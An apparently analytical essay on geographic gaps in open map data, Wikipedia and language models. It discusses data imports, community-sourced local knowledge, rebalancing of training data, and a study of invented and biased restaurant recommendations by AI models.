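In 2007, OpenStreetMap volunteers finished importing TIGER, the Census Bureau's street file, on their second attempt. According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki, they had to stop the first in November 2006 and delete its data because of errors. The second import also introduced errors. Some of the data for Othello, Washington, was badly out of date, and a mapper in Utah has complained of many imported rural roads that don't exist.

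Mappers have long disagreed about whether imports help. Ramm (2017) wrote in *Scientific paper on "Information Seeding"* that some expected an import to start a local community of mappers, while others feared that too much importing would stunt one.

*Information Seeding and Knowledge Production in Online Communities* tested how importing map data into OpenStreetMap affects later contributions. Because of an oversight during the import, about 60 per cent of US counties received a complete census map and the rest received a less complete one. People later contributed significantly less in the counties with the complete map, and the map's long-term quality was lower there. The proposed reason is that people care less about a map if they didn't draw its basic features themselves.

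The complete map benefited densely populated urban areas and did not discourage the most committed mappers, so the harm seems to have fallen mainly on less dense areas, where the case for imports is usually strongest. But the study compared fuller imports with less complete ones, so it can't show that rural counties would have been better off with none. Evidence from China, where the law blocked imports and much of the rural map was missing, suggests they would not have been. An import that supplied the roads but left shops, paths and local names to residents might avoid some of the harm, though that would need testing.

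According to *Open government geospatial data on buildings for planning sustainable and resilient cities* (2021), government data can include the outline of every building, and a single organisation can check its quality. But governments may struggle to keep the data current, whereas volunteers, if any live nearby, can correct a map on the day a shop closes. Governments also often publish their data in scattered places under different licences.

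### Letting software write and draw

Johnson and colleagues concluded that rural areas need a form of peer production in which software does more of the work. They pointed to tools such as Reasonator, which writes sentences from the facts in Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database. Such a tool could name a town's mayor or well-known residents, which a bot working from census tables could not. They also suggested testing these tools on rural articles, since many were so poor that a failure would do little harm.

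That argument was more persuasive in 2016 than it is now. Developers train language models on Wikipedia, sometimes several times over, so an error in an article with few readers can still reach many people. Reasonator also can't name a mayor unless somebody has entered the name in Wikidata, so it wouldn't fix the shortage of local editors. A current language model could reword thousands of census-based town articles so that no two looked alike. The articles would then pass filters that remove near-copies, but they would contain no new facts about the towns.

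For maps, Johnson and colleagues proposed software that finds buildings in satellite images or copies opening hours from businesses' websites. But building outlines leave out a lot of information. In Othello, mappers had already traced most of the buildings, so drawing outlines automatically would have added little, yet most of the institutions surveyed for *Global contributors, local maps* had no correct label.

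Street-level photographs would be more useful, because they show shop signs. OpenStreetMap's editor offers two collections of them for Othello, the newest from 2023, but mappers don't seem to have used them much. Software that read the signs could add many names at once, though it would miss shops that opened after the photographs were taken.

Bulk editing can also widen the gap between chains and local businesses, because family-run shops have to be updated one at a time. Mappers whose work included Othello often added web addresses or opening hours to hundreds of branches of one chain in a single edit.

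### Finding people who know the place

Johnson and colleagues proposed, but did not test, that city volunteers "adopt" a rural region, learn about it and become its specialist editors. Doing this for every rural county would take a very large number of volunteers. Core urban counties had 4.8 times as many residents per Wikipedia article as the most rural ones. If people everywhere edited at the same rate, the most rural counties would need 3.8 extra editors for each one they had to match the number of editors per article in core urban counties. The most rural counties have 5.4 per cent of the population and core urban counties have 30.8 per cent, so the extra editors would equal about two-thirds of the editors in core urban counties (3.8 × 5.4 / 30.8 ≈ 0.67).

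Mass adoption also looks unlikely because most OpenStreetMap mappers keep to the same kinds of places. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues instead recommended recruiting and keeping people who already concentrate on one rural region, such as the mapper in northern Maine. The 27 busiest rural mappers made a quarter of all rural edits, so another 27 like them would raise the total by about a quarter. Mappers who concentrate on national parks are less promising, because they probably know the trails better than the nearby towns.

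Universities can bring in people with local knowledge. In late 2025, a new mapper added ten Othello businesses, including some that serve mainly Latino customers, using a hashtag common among students and staff at Central Washington University. Lecturers there often ask students to map a place they know. Ten is a lot for a town with so few businesses on the map. But students may stop once they have their grade, and shops open and close, so somebody has to keep checking each place.

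### Accounts that residents control

Some local knowledge isn't in any official record or on any shop sign. *Collective Narrative Grounding* (Gao, Yousufi and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) described a way to collect it with residents' consent and supply it to a language model. The researchers held three workshops with 24 people in Atlanta. Participants marked places that interested them on a satellite image of the neighbourhood projected onto a table, and told stories about those places. One described walking home from a festival for almost an hour in muddy boots, along a route without proper pavements.

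Under the proposed method, researchers transcribe the stories and split them into short units. They record the place, the time and any factual claims in each unit, such as the lack of pavements. Residents check the units and can dispute or withdraw them. When somebody asks a question, a program finds the relevant units and gives them to the model, which uses and cites them in its answer. This is a form of grounding, which means giving a model search results or verified records to answer from.

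The researchers have not yet tested whether the stories improve a model's answers. They put 20 questions from the workshops to GPT-5 without giving it the stories. Four answers were fully correct, 12 were partly correct or vague, and three were wrong, which leaves one unaccounted for. The stories contained the missing facts in most cases where GPT-5 fell short, which is unsurprising because the questions and stories came from the same workshops. A better test would give the model the stories and then ask it questions written by other residents.

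The researchers also sorted 1,000 wrong answers from the LocalBench test of US counties by type of error. Missing facts made up 31.8 per cent, cultural misunderstandings 23.4 per cent, confusion between places 12.4 per cent and outdated information 9.1 per cent. They argued that local accounts could help with all four types, which together made up 76.7 per cent of the errors. That figure is an upper limit, because local accounts would help only if they included the right facts.

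Consent is hardest to manage for the most useful stories, because the details that make a story useful to a model also make the people in it easier to identify. People may agree to share something in a workshop and regret it when a chatbot repeats it to strangers. Deleting a story takes it out of use if the model looks up stories each time it answers, but removing it is much harder once a developer has trained a model on it. The residents who have time for workshops may not represent the rest, and in a village a few people could decide which version of a local dispute the model repeats.

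Gao and colleagues raised a similar concern in the LocalBench paper about their own use of posts from local Reddit forums, which people had written for a particular community. They recommended that communities choose whether to take part, advise researchers on building datasets and share in the benefits.

Mozilla Data Collective applies the same idea to speech and other data. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it grew partly out of Common Voice, a project to which volunteers donate recordings, and aims to let people control the data they create. In the Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction*, the collective lists consent to collect, look after and distribute recordings among its main principles. Recordings could be especially valuable for languages that rural people speak but seldom write.

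### Changing the mix of training data

Developers could also increase the share of existing rural text in the training data. In stratified sampling, they sort documents into groups, such as urban and rural, and choose what share of the training data comes from each. Suppose 90 of a corpus's 1,000 documents are rural and the developers want a rural share of 15 per cent. They can discard 400 of the other documents, which loses information about cities, or use each rural document an average of 1.8 times, which adds no new rural facts. Both methods require knowing which documents are rural, but most web pages contain no address or coordinates.

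*The Effect of Population and “Structural” Biases on Social Media-based Algorithms* (Johnson, McMahon and colleagues, 2017) tests rebalancing on two programs that guess where Twitter users are. The aim was to separate two possible causes of poor results for rural people: under-representation in the training data, and structural bias, meaning worse performance that remains when the group is fairly represented.

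The first program estimates where each word tends to occur from 30,000 tweets with known coordinates, then combines the words of a new tweet to find its most likely origin. It also uses details such as the user's time zone. The second program uses social ties, linking people who have mentioned each other and placing each person at the median location of the contacts it has already located. It started from 24,000 users with known locations, or 6,000 in the rural-only version because there were too few rural users.

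A guess counted as correct if it was within 100 kilometres. "Urban" here means the counties in large metropolitan areas, and "rural" means all nonmetropolitan counties.

| Program and training data | Rural share of training data | Urban guesses correct | Rural guesses correct | All guesses correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, as collected | 9.0% | 23.0% | 9.9% | 20.6% |
| Text, matched to population | 15.0% | 22.1% | 10.5% | 20.4% |
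| Text, urban only | 0% | 27.6% | 4.9% | 19.5% |
| Text, rural only | 100% | 5.0% | 17.9% | 6.8% |
| Social ties, as collected | 5.2% | 25.7% | 20.6% | 25.0% |
| Social ties, matched to population | 15.0% | 20.6% | 39.2% | 22.2% |
| Social ties, urban only | 0% | 27.0% | 5.0% | 22.3% |
| Social ties, rural only | 100% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 3.8% |

With the data as collected, the text program located urban tweets correctly 2.3 times as often as rural ones. Matching the sample to the population barely changed this. Even when trained only on rural tweets, the program located just 17.9 per cent of rural tweets correctly, compared with 23.0 per cent of urban tweets under ordinary training. Using up to twice as much training data did not close the gap, so at least part of it was structural.

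For the social-ties program, matching the sample to the population nearly doubled rural accuracy. This accuracy covers only users for whom the program could suggest a location, who made up 8.1 per cent of rural users before the matching and 9.5 per cent afterwards. The share of all rural users whom it located correctly therefore rose from about 1.7 to 3.7 per cent, while the urban share fell from about 3.4 to 2.6 per cent.

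However, rebalancing raised the rural share of the data by two-thirds for the text program and nearly tripled it for the social-ties program. That may explain some of the difference in results, but not why the text program still did poorly with only rural data.

Johnson, McMahon and colleagues suggested several structural causes. Tweets from the most urban counties contained 25 per cent more words tied to particular places than those from the most rural ones. Place names and expressions used nationwide tend to point the program towards cities, where most users are. The program also applied the same distances everywhere, although a school mascot's name can identify a small part of a city or a very large rural district. In the social-ties program, 90 per cent of the links between users with known locations joined people in the same class of county. Adding rural users therefore helped their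 rural contacts but had little effect on most city users.

Rebalancing can lower a program's overall score because most Twitter users are urban. The text program's best overall result, 21.0 per cent, came from removing a quarter of the rural training data, which cut rural accuracy to 6.8 per cent. A developer who looked only at the overall score would choose that version.

### Would rebalancing work for language models?

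The text program's results are a reason for modest expectations of a geographically balanced corpus, but they may not apply to language models. A rural tweet about lunch may contain no clue to where it came from, and no amount of training would change that. But a language model can learn when a town's cannery closed if its training text includes the date. In the retraining experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues, removing documents about certain facts lowered accuracy on those facts and barely affected others, so in that respect a language model is more like the social-ties program.

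Some structural problems would probably remain. In the earlier example of two towns with the same name, the odds favoured the larger one 5 to 1. Adding two-thirds more text about the smaller town, the same increase as in the rebalanced tweets, would cut the odds only to 3 to 1, so the model would still usually answer about the wrong town. A corpus matched to the population would also have less text about each rural place, since rural areas have more places per resident.

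*MAPLE* (2026) describes a method that marks where training text came from without changing the amount of text. The researchers trained models with 500 million to 3 billion parameters on news articles and kept each article's web address in the training data. These models were better at adapting their answers to the country in question, and the effect was larger at 3 billion parameters than at 1 billion. Adding country and continent labels made little further difference. The method could help when a model answers for the wrong country, but it can't supply facts about a town that no article covers.

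Changing the quality filters might achieve more than resampling, because it could recover rural pages that developers now discard. Developers could keep the top-scoring tenth of pages from each region instead of the top tenth overall. They could also choose at random among pages that pass basic checks, as the developers of Apertus did for smaller languages. Both changes would let in some lower-quality pages. Researchers would have to run the filters on pages from known counties to find out how many rural pages each change would recover.

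### Restaurants that don't exist

Grounding can improve a model's answers without retraining. In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro tested this on restaurant recommendations in 304 neighbourhoods of Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. They used five models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and invented 320 users who differed in age, income, sex and whether they lived nearby or were visiting. They asked each model to name ten restaurants for every user in every neighbourhood, once from memory and once from a list of 100 real venues within five kilometres, for a total of 972,800 queries.

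| Average across cities and models | From memory | From a list |
|---|---|---|
| Names that matched no real venue | 31.1% | 0.0% |
| Real venues never named for any user | 94.2% | 41.5% |

The 31.1 per cent figure counts each different name once. If models repeat famous restaurants more often than invented ones, users would see a smaller share of inventions. Some of the unmatched restaurants may also be real, because the researchers checked the names against records from 2024, partly from Foursquare. When they repeated the check with listings from 2026, the rates for different neighbourhoods followed almost the same pattern (a correlation of 0.986), but the average could still have changed.

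Newer models invented fewer restaurants. The rate fell from 35.2 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 24.3 per cent for GPT-6 Luna, and from 31.7 to 23.5 per cent between two versions of Gemini Flash. Both newer models still left out more than 90 per cent of real venues.

Web search helped much less than the list. When GPT-6 Luna could search, it invented significantly fewer restaurants in only two of the five cities, and it left out significantly more of the real ones in three. The neighbourhoods where it invented the most were largely the same with and without search (correlation 0.88). Similarly, in LocalBench, search lowered one model's score on non-numerical questions. This is probably because a search finds more about well-documented places, whereas the list gave the same details, a name and an address, for every restaurant.

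### Which restaurants get chosen

The 94.2 per cent figure is less serious than it sounds, since no assistant needs to name every restaurant in a big city. The result with the list is more informative. For each neighbourhood, a model made 3,200 choices from 100 venues, an average of 32 per venue. If it had chosen at random, practically every venue would have appeared, yet 41.5 per cent never did. But recommending involves being selective, and a model that gave every user the same ten restaurants would have left out 90 per cent.

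More worryingly, the number of reviews on Yelp, a review site, predicted whether a restaurant was chosen about 14 times as strongly as its average rating did. All five models also left out the same 18.8 per cent of the listed venues, compared with the 2.0 per cent expected if they had chosen independently, so a restaurant that one assistant leaves out can't rely on the others to include it.

The fall from 94.2 to 41.5 per cent also doesn't mean that the list brought more restaurants to people's attention. In an area with 2,000 restaurants, a model that named 5.8 per cent from memory would mention 116, while one that named 58.5 per cent of a list of 100 would mention only 58 or 59. A longer list, or a fresh sample for each request, would give more restaurants a chance of being mentioned.

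The table shows how each neighbourhood trait was related to each problem, with the other traits held constant. A positive number means the problem was worse where the trait was higher, and "n.s." means the result was not statistically significant.

| Trait | Invented names | Real venues never named from memory | Listed venues never chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to local venues | −0.098 | −0.009 | n.s. |
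| Yelp reviews | −0.029 | −0.004 | −0.016 |
| Share of graduates | −0.053 | n.s. | 0.009 |
| Household income | 0.044 | n.s. | n.s. |
| Population density | −0.013 | −0.005 | 0.019 |
| Share of residents who walk to work | 0.018 | n.s. | 0.008 |

The models invented information more often about richer neighbourhoods than about poorer ones, perhaps because richer neighbourhoods have more small, exclusive restaurants that locals know but few people write about. They did so less often where more residents had degrees.

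When the models answered from memory, they invented more names and missed more real venues in less dense neighbourhoods, but when given a list of venues, they ignored more of them in denser neighbourhoods. Chen and colleagues did not explain this reversal, but the list evidently removed the disadvantage of low density among these urban neighbourhoods.

Recommendations also depended on who was asking. Restaurants suggested to the highest-income users cost more than twice as much per transaction as those suggested to the lowest-income users, and tourists got more expensive suggestions than residents. Some of this may be sensible, but 8 of the 13 significant differences between groups remained when the researchers gave every user the same generous budget.

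### Where the money would go

Chen and colleagues then simulated what would happen if people followed the models' advice for a tenth of their restaurant visits. The change for restaurant i is

change in visits = α × (mᵢ − vᵢ) × N

Here N is the number of restaurant visits in the neighbourhood, vᵢ is the restaurant's share of those visits, mᵢ is its share of the model's recommendations, and α is 0.1. A restaurant with 2 per cent of 10,000 visits and 5 per cent of the recommendations would gain 30 visits. The researchers multiplied each change by the restaurant's median spending per transaction.

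The average independent restaurant gained about $14,300 a year, while the average McDonald's lost about $42,400. Fast-food outlets overall lost an average of about $13,500 and cafés about $3,900. Seafood restaurants and bars gained an average of more than $20,000.

Many restaurants lose visits, which these averages don't show. If a model never recommends a restaurant, mᵢ is zero and the restaurant loses a tenth of its visits, even if it is independent. The simulation also treats all visits as equally likely to change. Somebody who stops at McDonald's on the way to work probably won't consult a chatbot first, so the simulation may overestimate the losses for chains.

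The gains for independent restaurants may be consistent with Thebault-Spieker's warning that missing map data sends drivers past rural cafés to urban chains. The models may favour independent restaurants with hundreds of reviews and still leave out a rural café with three.

### What a list could do for a village

All 304 neighbourhoods were in large cities, so applying the results to a village takes some guesswork. In a village with four places to eat, a model asked for ten could name all four, so selective attention would matter much less and the completeness of the list would matter more. In Othello, a list based on OpenStreetMap would have included a much larger share of the chain businesses than of the others. A model restricted to that list would stop inventing places but would still favour the chains.

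Official records could fill some of the gaps. Restaurants generally need a licence, for example, although a food bank or a church may not. *Global contributors, local maps* reports that Google Maps is usually more complete than OpenStreetMap in that part of the United States, but also lacks many businesses.

Checking a list for a small town takes fairly little work. The Othello survey covered 6.8 kilometres of pavement in one day. A county could make a similar walk part of its rural proofing before it offers residents an assistant that depends on such a list.
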